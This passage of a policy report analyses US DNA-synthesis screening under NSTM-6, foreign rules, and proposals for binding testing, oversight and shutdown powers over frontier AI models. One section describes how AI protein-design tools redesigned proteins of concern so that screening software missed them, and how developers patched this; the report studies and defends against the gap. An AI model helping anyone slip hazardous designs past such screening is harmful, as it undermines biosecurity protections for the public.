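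A violation can mean immediate loss of funding and up to five years without access to federal money, and the funding agency can impose these penalties without going to court. According to NTI, one researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. A large university could therefore lose far more than one grant, which gives its administrators a strong reason to control purchasing centrally. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

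A penalty this severe may be hard to use. An agency might hesitate to cut off a major research hospital because one scientist ordered from the wrong company, and if universities came to expect leniency, the threat would deter them much less. Smaller penalties for careless purchases would be easier to impose consistently.

The penalties also fall mainly on the buyer. A supplier that receives no federal money has no grant to lose, and NSTM-6 does not fine it for selling unscreened DNA to a private customer. Its main incentive to comply is access to federally funded customers, which is probably enough for a company that sells mostly to universities. A company with few federally funded customers could forgo their business.

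### The timetable to October 2027

NSTM-6 takes effect in phases over 340 days, ending around 11 October 2027. The health department cannot publish a useful list of suppliers until NIST has verified some screeners, so a delay at NIST would hold up the later steps.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2024 | OSTP publishes the framework |
| 26 April 2025 | Planned start of the framework's first stage |
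| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 calls for a replacement within 90 days |
| 13 October 2026 | Planned start of screening at 50 nucleotides under the framework |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues NSTM-6 |
| October 2027 | NSTM-6 is due to be in full force |

The policy change has therefore delayed the requirement to screen at 50 nucleotides by about a year, but the government should get screening that has been tested. The health department's 2023 guidance already recommends screening at 50 nucleotides, and parts of it remain in place as voluntary advice until the new policy is fully in force.

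### Private buyers, older machines and later presidents

NSTM-6 does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Someone planning an attack is also unlikely to seek federal funding. The policy calls for agencies to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but it provides no means of achieving this.

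Federal buyers may still affect how other customers' orders are screened, because a supplier that has paid for verified screening may find it simpler to screen every order than to keep two systems. Esvelt hopes that companies will do so. No company has to, however, and NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers gains little by paying for verified screening. NSTM-6's preamble acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

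The government could have used funding conditions more broadly. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed applying the rule to entire organisations that receive federal money, so that a university would have to use compliant suppliers for its privately funded projects too. This would have closed part of the gap without a new law, though a company with no grants could still have bought from any supplier.

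Older benchtop machines are another gap. Gronvall points out that the policy applies only to new ones, although laboratories already own many that can run without a screener's permission. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the machines back but does not require either. This gap should shrink as machines wear out, but a government that wanted faster results would probably have to pay for replacements or require registration. Esvelt also considers some of the policy's key wording vague and thinks a determined attacker might get around the screening threshold.

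NSTM-6 is also an executive policy, so a later president could weaken or withdraw it. It calls for a review at least every four years. One administration has already announced a standard that the next replaced. ARI wants Congress to write the requirement into law to prevent "policy whiplash between administrations", which could discourage suppliers from investing in good screening software if they expect the rule to disappear in 2029.

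### AI-redesigned proteins

Screening software has traditionally compared each order with known sequences from dangerous organisms and flagged close matches. AI protein-design tools weaken this method because they can propose proteins that might work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that current screening tools could miss novel sequences of concern designed by AI.

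Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this problem in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in 2025. They used openly available AI tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer and ran the results through screening software that suppliers use. The software could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. The researchers then worked with its developers on updates, and the updated software caught on average about 97% of the redesigned sequences that the researchers judged most likely to keep their function.

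The study is encouraging because the developers found and fixed the weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it. But the roughly 3% that still got through are hard to interpret because the researchers predicted which proteins would work and did not make them, so some might be harmless. The updates also addressed the design tools available at the time, and newer tools may require further updates.

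The long-term answer is to screen for what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. In 2010 the National Academies concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Hopkins reports that methods are now emerging, partly through NIST's work, for measuring what screening tools can detect and for judging whether a sequence is dangerous. If screening rules set standards for those abilities, suppliers would have to keep up with new design tools, whereas they could comply with a fixed list even after it went out of date.

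Stricter screening also costs more. As software flags more unfamiliar sequences, it will raise more false alarms, and an expert has to investigate each one. Suppliers have complained for years about a shortage of these experts. Some developers have tried to reduce the burden with free tools. SecureDNA, which began at the MIT Media Lab, fully automates the comparison of orders with a database of dangerous sequences. It encrypts both, so that customers' designs stay private and nobody can use the database as a guide to dangerous sequences.

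### The open letter and the bills in Congress

On 3 June 2026 a large group of scientists, technologists and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory for synthetic DNA and the equipment that makes it (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter.

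OpenAI and the other AI developers would give up little by supporting such a law, because the duties would fall on another industry. Screening is also a second line of defence if their own safeguards fail. The DNA companies' support is more significant because they would have to do the screening, although those that already screen would benefit from a law that made their competitors pay for it too. Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, have also endorsed screening bills.

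According to ARI (2026), the Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023 was the first bill in Congress to propose mandatory screening standards. In 2024, five Republicans and five Democrats urged the White House to impose them. The two main screening bills now before Congress are S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require every supplier that sells to US customers to screen orders, however those customers are funded, according to Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. H.R. 10197, also bipartisan, aims to improve the security of DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). That wording suggests it would also apply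 beyond federally funded research.

**Regulator.** S. 3741 would set up a system to assess suppliers through audits and adversarial testing. It would also order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers, which many agencies share. NTI wants the sponsors of the two bills to combine them and have the Commerce Department write binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test the screeners, including with AI-designed sequences. This division seems sensible because NIST is mainly a scientific body and has little experience of punishing companies.

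Hopkins notes that S. 3741 proposes a concrete enforcement mechanism. A combined bill would need one that doesn't depend on withholding grants, because a private supplier may receive no federal funding. Fines larger than the savings from skipping screening would be the most direct method, and a power to stop sales would help against a supplier that treated fines as a business cost.

Neither bill is likely to pass in its present form. H.R. 10197 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August, late in the two-year term. Both bills will lapse if they haven't become law by the time the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the 120th Congress, but it will get a new number and must go through committee again. NTI hopes for a combined law early in the new Congress, which would let regulators build on NSTM-6 while NIST is still writing its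 standards.

States could act sooner. California has had a law on gene-synthesis purchases by its public universities since 2022, and legislators in California and New York have introduced broader screening bills. A law in a state with a large biotechnology industry could affect many private buyers, although suppliers would prefer a single national rule.

### Measures in other countries

The European Union has proposed a rule that covers private buyers from the start. The table, which draws mainly on Hopkins, compares it with policy elsewhere.

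| Place | Measure | Who must screen | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers that want federally funded customers | Loss of funding and False Claims Act suits against buyers |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU | Audits, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover |
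| United Kingdom | Guidance, October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | None |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill, under consideration | Suppliers, under details that a regulator would set | For the regulator's framework to settle |
| China | No national policy on screening | Nobody, though some large suppliers screen voluntarily | None |

Under the EU's proposed Biotech Act, member states would audit suppliers, focusing on those that pose the greatest risk. A supplier with a worldwide turnover of €200 million could face a fine of up to €10 million for failing to screen. The act's weakness may be uneven enforcement, since each country would do its own audits and some have little expertise in this field. Hopkins expects the EU to adopt the act in 2027, and suppliers have no duties under it until then.

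In Britain, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets baseline expectations for everyone who supplies, uses or passes on synthetic DNA, and also covers the machines that make it. Its scope is wider than NSTM-6's, but suppliers face no penalty for ignoring it, and British research funding carries no condition comparable to the American one.

New Zealand's bill would make screening compulsory for private companies too. It stalled in early 2026 because it would also change the country's rules on genetically modified organisms, which are much more controversial than screening. The screening requirement might have passed more easily in a separate bill.

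China has no national screening policy, but two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the IGSC and attest that they follow its protocol. American rules may give foreign suppliers another reason to screen. Hopkins estimates that US customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. It also estimates that a US requirement could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the US. The second estimate depends on rules for the whole American market, but NSTM-6 covers only the federally funded part.

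Many DNA suppliers may never need American customers. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) uses a global map of more than 700 suppliers and reports that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify, though some of the others may screen without publicising it. Zakaria and colleagues think that governments without screening rules, especially in poorer countries, usually have not yet considered the issue, rather than being opposed to screening. If so, free software and a model law could help more than diplomatic pressure.

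The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while DNA stays cheap and easy for legitimate scientists to buy (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If there are still about 700 suppliers in 2030, more than 560 would need to screen to meet the first goal.

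## Proposals for binding federal rules, and the objections

Screening DNA orders can stop an attacker at a late stage, but no US federal law requires AI developers to test whether their models help with earlier stages. Several 2026 proposals would require such testing. They differ on who should judge the results, and not all would let the government stop a model's release.

One of the strictest proposals is Hamza Chaudhry's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published on 4 December. Congress has not passed it. It would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Testing before use covers more than testing before release, because a developer's staff may work with a model for months before customers can. During that time, an employee could misuse the model or someone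 could steal it.

The ban would be harder to apply because nobody can be sure what a model can do in biology until someone has trained and tested it. In practice, the ban would probably work as an order to shut a model down after an alarming result. Legislators would also have to decide whether a government laboratory could keep such a model for work on vaccines. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing before release for models at the "true frontier", but only for an "evidence-based conversation" about putting the most dangerous capabilities off-limits.

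Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had a process for reviewing models, according to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. The bill is mainly about superintelligence, but the agency would also monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities. A new department could take years to set up, and a pause that long would hold back medical uses of AI as well as dangerous ones.

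### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, proposes regulating AI much as the United States regulates nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them.

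Developers now set their own thresholds, even under the Californian and European rules, so public hazard levels would fill a gap. The paper bases its proposal on the CDC's biosafety levels, which set out the precautions for laboratory work with a particular microbe. But those levels rest on decades of experience with known organisms, and nobody has comparable experience with AI models. Active Site's laboratory trial alone took more than a year to set up and run. In six months, the agencies could write levels based on benchmarks and red-teaming, but would have to revise them as better evidence came in.

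Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the facilities and models, and check the safeguards while developers were still building them. The Pentagon already stations inspectors in its contractors' factories, and bank regulators do something similar. Examiners on site could see an alarming test result within hours, whereas California may not learn of one until a whistleblower reports it.

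Examiners who spend years inside a company can come to see things its way, which is one reason bank regulators rotate theirs. Staffing would also be a problem, because placing five examiners at each of the nine companies on SecureBio's dashboard would require 45 people, more than all the new posts in CAISI's requested expansion. The paper proposes no budget. It also gives the examiners no explicit power to delay a release, so a company could launch despite their objections.

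### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, would bind far fewer developers than the EU's AI Act. Both use a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the framework would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The two financial tests answer the objection that binding rules would crush small firms and academic research. A university could not come close to either figure. But a company with $300 million in AI revenue and a research budget of $600 million would also be exempt, even if its model matched the previous year's leading models in biology. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later. For biological risk, it would be better to have one from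 the start. A small company whose model did badly on a cheap screening test could face the full duties, while other small companies and universities could remain exempt.

Covered developers would have to test for four risks, including biological weapons. They would publish the results with each significantly more capable model and publish a general risk report every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to start engaging an outside evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, test the most capable models and publish a review, including whether it disagreed with the company.

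Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic offers several options for stopping a dangerous model. An agency could ban a developer from releasing more models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Congress could require the agency to go to court first, and could forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

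By October the company had turned some of this into a draft bill, which it reportedly presented to lawmakers. Tech Times' *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government act against advanced models only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the threshold was 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model.

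Critics said the draft let technology companies dictate an acceptable number of deaths. That seems unfair, since the figures describe the harm a model might cause, and the government could act before anyone died. California's law uses the same two figures. The word "imminent" deserves more criticism. An attacker might need months to prepare a biological attack after getting a model's help, so a court could reasonably find on launch day that the danger was serious but not imminent.

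Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His outline includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. It also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is aimed at AI systems that speed up AI research and would not by itself keep a model with dangerous biological skills from the public. The power to block training matters more for biology because it could stop a developer before there were any weights to steal or publish.

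David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge is worth taking seriously because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published plans for regulating their own industry. A large developer can afford compliance staff and may welcome rules that a new competitor would find expensive. Anthropic's financial thresholds make this less likely, since they exempt the start-ups that such rules would be meant to keep out. Capture could still happen if the companies wrote the standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Congress to require independent audits and to have the government, "not AI companies", write the standards.

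### Licensed private verifiers

The most developed proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would license private companies to do the auditing, an idea that a Belfer Center paper has also put forward. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and referrals to two committees.

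A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive incident reports. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. These requirements would go significantly further than California's law, which lets developers limit their obligations by promising little.

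The table compares the bill with the two proposals that are closest to it in detail.

| Element | Anthropic's June framework | Hazard levels and examiners | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers with high AI revenue or research spending | Companies developing the most advanced models | Large frontier developers |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, plus the financial tests | The model's hazard level | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds |
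| Test | The developer's own tests for four risks, with an outside review | Safeguards must match the government's hazard level | Adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk |
| Who verifies | Independent evaluators, perhaps licensed | Federal examiners inside the company | Licensed private verifiers |
| Who pays | Developers pay for their own tests; public or pooled money supports evaluators | No budget | $100 million a year for CAISI in an earlier draft |
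| Breach | Fines that rise with revenue and repetition | Liability and penalties for concealing serious risks in defence work | Verifiers can lose their licences |
| Power to stop a release | Several options, with or without a court | None stated | Commerce can suspend or limit a model in an emergency |

PolicyRisk summarises the emergency power as covering models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", so it would raise the same difficulty as Anthropic's draft. PolicyRisk lists the bill's revenue thresholds as $50 million and, for very large firms, $5 billion. The lower threshold would cover many more companies than Anthropic's. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by rule but would presumably need Congress to lower them, even if dangerous biological skills became cheap enough for smaller firms to train.

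CAISI's funding is uncertain. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, moved it out of NIST and put it in charge of the verifiers, according to LawAI. The separate CAISI bill that a House committee approved in June would authorise $20 million.

Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods because the law would not prescribe a single test. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate. But because developers would choose their own verifiers, competition could also reward leniency. The threat of losing a licence may not prevent this, because a weak biological audit might never be discovered unless somebody misused the model.

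Anthropic suggests that a government agency could better protect against what it calls "evaluator shopping" by rating evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators so that none depended on a single customer. If Congress adopts private verification, random assignment would probably protect evaluators' independence more than any rule about disclosing conflicts of interest.

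### Are the tests ready?

The objection that biological tests are too immature to carry legal weight is strongest against plans that depend on auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. According to the paper, the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. The institute says building them would take several years, work that the blueprint covers in single sentences.

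Anthropic also accepts that there is no mature system of independent evaluation, but it would still require outside reviews within six months. These positions can be reconciled because evaluators don't need a settled pass mark to check whether a company ran the tests it described, whether it tested the model without safeguards and whether its conclusions follow from the results. Blocking a release would require a pass mark, or at least a clear finding of serious danger, so Congress could reasonably require the reviews first and set the pass mark later.

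Waiting for perfect tests also has a drawback, because the models keep changing. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now produce most of the software written at the biggest AI developers. A regulator that spent those four years perfecting a test would have ended up with one designed for obsolete models.

### Bills that would put the government in charge of tests

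Senators have been proposing compulsory federal tests of AI models since 2024, when Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department. Developers would have used a "take-home test" from the office to check their models for extreme risks, including biological ones, before deployment, according to Sen. Hassan's office (*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

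In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing programme at the Department of Energy instead. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part before deploying them or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no biological pass mark, so a developer could do badly on a test and still meet its main duty, which is to take part.

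The department has supercomputers, security clearances and long experience with weapons research, so it is a sensible place for classified biological tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* predicts that industry and civil-liberties groups will question giving an energy agency control over which models reach the market. It also quotes a paper by Ho and two colleagues, who warn that testing before deployment "cannot identify all AI risks" by itself. Ho also wants incident reporting, but the bill has no standing system for it.

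In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government act after a model is released. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The bill would give the government a clearer legal basis than the export controls it used in June. Developers could not comply for open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

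Congress often attaches unrelated measures to the annual defence bill because it passes almost every year. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that the main AI question in this year's bill was whether to tighten controls on chip exports. Tighter controls might slow foreign developers but would not require anyone to test a model for biological risk.

### If a model fails two weeks before launch

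Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 15 March. On 1 March its testers find that beginners can still get substantial help with a biological weapon, even with the safeguards on. New filters can take months to build, so the developer has to choose between delaying the release and launching a dangerous model.

Suppose Congress adopts the version of Anthropic's June framework in which an agency must go to court and may not rely on its own view of the risk. The developer does not have to ask permission or tell the agency about the result on 1 March. The outside evaluator might not know about it either, because it reviews a risk report that appears every six months. If the developer launches, it must publish a summary of the test, and it faces penalties if it lies.

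The agency can act once the company's own assessment, or the evaluator's, finds that the model "as deployed" poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Because of the words "as deployed", there is no violation until launch day. The agency could then ask a court for a fast order, but customers would already have the model. The prospect of a large fine would probably persuade most companies to wait, but perhaps not one that was short of money and about to lose its lead.

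Resident examiners would probably learn of the result on 1 March or soon after. They would compare the safeguards with the government's hazard level and tell the company that the safeguards were inadequate. The government would then have two weeks' warning, but the proposal gives it no explicit power to act on that warning. It could press the company to delay, or resort to an export-control letter, which would raise the same legal doubts as in the Anthropic case.

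The two designs complement each other, and Congress could combine them by requiring developers to report a failed biological test within a day or two and by automatically postponing the launch for a short period, perhaps 30 days, while an agency decided whether to go to court. The delay would not require a finding that the danger is imminent. An innocent developer would lose a month of sales, which is a real loss in this market but small compared with the harm the delay guards against.

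### Liability and insurance

Some people would prefer to let developers release what they like and hold them liable for any damage. Then the government would not have to design a test, and a company, which knows its product best, would have a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were considering a "duty of care" for AI companies, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions. As the title suggests, they wanted to combine the duty with a power to block models and did not expect it to be enough alone.

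Liability would be especially weak against biological weapons. Victims would have to show that a particular model had helped the attacker, which could be difficult if the attacker had used several models and published sources such as textbooks. A judge might also decide that the legal cause of the deaths was the attacker's crime rather than the developer's carelessness.

The size of the harm is a deeper problem. Imagine a model that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is:

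0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion a year

If the developer has only $100 billion to pay claims before it goes bankrupt, its expected bill is:

0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million a year

The developer would therefore have a financial reason to spend only about a hundredth of what the risk justified. The probabilities are invented, but any company has a reason to spend too little when the damage could exceed everything it owns.

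Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap a little, because an insurer has to consider a disaster in advance and could demand biological tests as a condition of cover. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are none here. They also dislike risks that could produce enormous claims at once. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act, which requires operators to carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and caps their total liability. Nuclear plants also have safety inspectors, so the precedent supports insurance as an addition to regulation.

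A safe harbour would protect developers from some lawsuits if their models had passed an approved test. This could encourage testing without a mandate, and it might appeal to smaller firms that could not survive a long court case. But it would protect a developer even if the test was poor, which is a serious flaw while the tests are immature. Anthropic opposes giving companies immunity, or even a presumption in their favour, merely for complying with a federal regime. It supports narrower legal protection for developers that share information about biological threats with one another and the government.

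A court could instead treat a passed test as some evidence of care. Victims could rebut that evidence, and a company would lose the benefit of it if it had hidden a known danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* takes a similar position on concealment in defence work. It warns that legal protections written for makers of traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail, and suggests that companies could face civil liability and penalties if they knowingly concealed serious risks from the government or recklessly ignored warning signs.

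### Foreign open-weight models

These designs all work poorly for models that foreign companies publish for anyone to download. Congress can regulate a Chinese developer that sells in the United States or an American cloud company that hosts Chinese weights, but it has no practical way to regulate people who run the weights on their own computers. Opponents of binding rules conclude that the rules would burden American developers while attackers used other models.

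This is the most serious of the objections, and better drafting cannot remove it. But the British institute's estimate that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones suggests that compulsory tests would still gain some time. They would also show the government what people would soon be able to do with open models, early enough to warn DNA suppliers and hospitals. That benefit depends on officials seeing the results, so it is a reason to make reporting compulsory even if Congress decides against blocking releases.

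Rules on American developers can also slow the spread of capabilities abroad. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to monitor for unauthorised distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities from its answers, and would create channels for reporting it to the government and other developers. Microsoft proposes wider checks on customers' identities, scaled to the risk. Neither measure would help with a model that a foreign laboratory built independently.

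### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Vaccines and disease detection work against both natural outbreaks and attacks, whichever AI model the attacker used, so a critic can argue that Congress should spend its money on them. Anthropic recommends such measures alongside the duties it proposes for developers. They include monitoring that can spot an unfamiliar pathogen, stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers, cleaner air in public buildings and medicines that work against many viruses. Anthropic also wants binding standards for privately funded laboratories and compulsory screening of DNA orders. Many of these measures take years to build, so a government cannot wait for an attack before starting on them.

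The argument is convincing about priorities within the health budget, but it is a much weaker case against binding rules, because developers would pay for most of the testing. Even the $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act is small by public health standards. In August 2025 the health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, and no AI testing programme was competing for that money. Vaccines also arrive too late to help the first victims of an outbreak.

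If Congress had to choose, vaccines and detection would be better protection than pre-release testing for open-weight models, because they still work after a dangerous model has spread. For hosted models, testing before release is probably the cheaper protection.

### What changes in January 2027

The FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the bills that only order studies will all lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI legislation, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

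Democrats won both houses in November's elections, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a hearing. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair. In October she set out six principles for dealing with catastrophic and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). They include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Continuous testing would suit biological risks well, because a safeguard can fail long after a model's launch. The principles are not yet a bill with a threshold or a penalty.

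Control of Congress is not enough to pass a binding federal law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump could veto the result. A law will therefore need Republican support, which will probably require some limit on state AI laws. The Senate draft from September would have overridden those laws. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, argues that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the state rules. The coalition behind the September letter wants federal standards to be a minimum that states can exceed.

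CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills made little progress, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. If Congress follows the same pattern, compulsory reporting and outside audits are more likely to pass than a ban or a licensing system. But several leading developers now accept some form of government power over dangerous models, which they did not when California and New York were writing their laws, so the new Congress may be able to go further than the states did.
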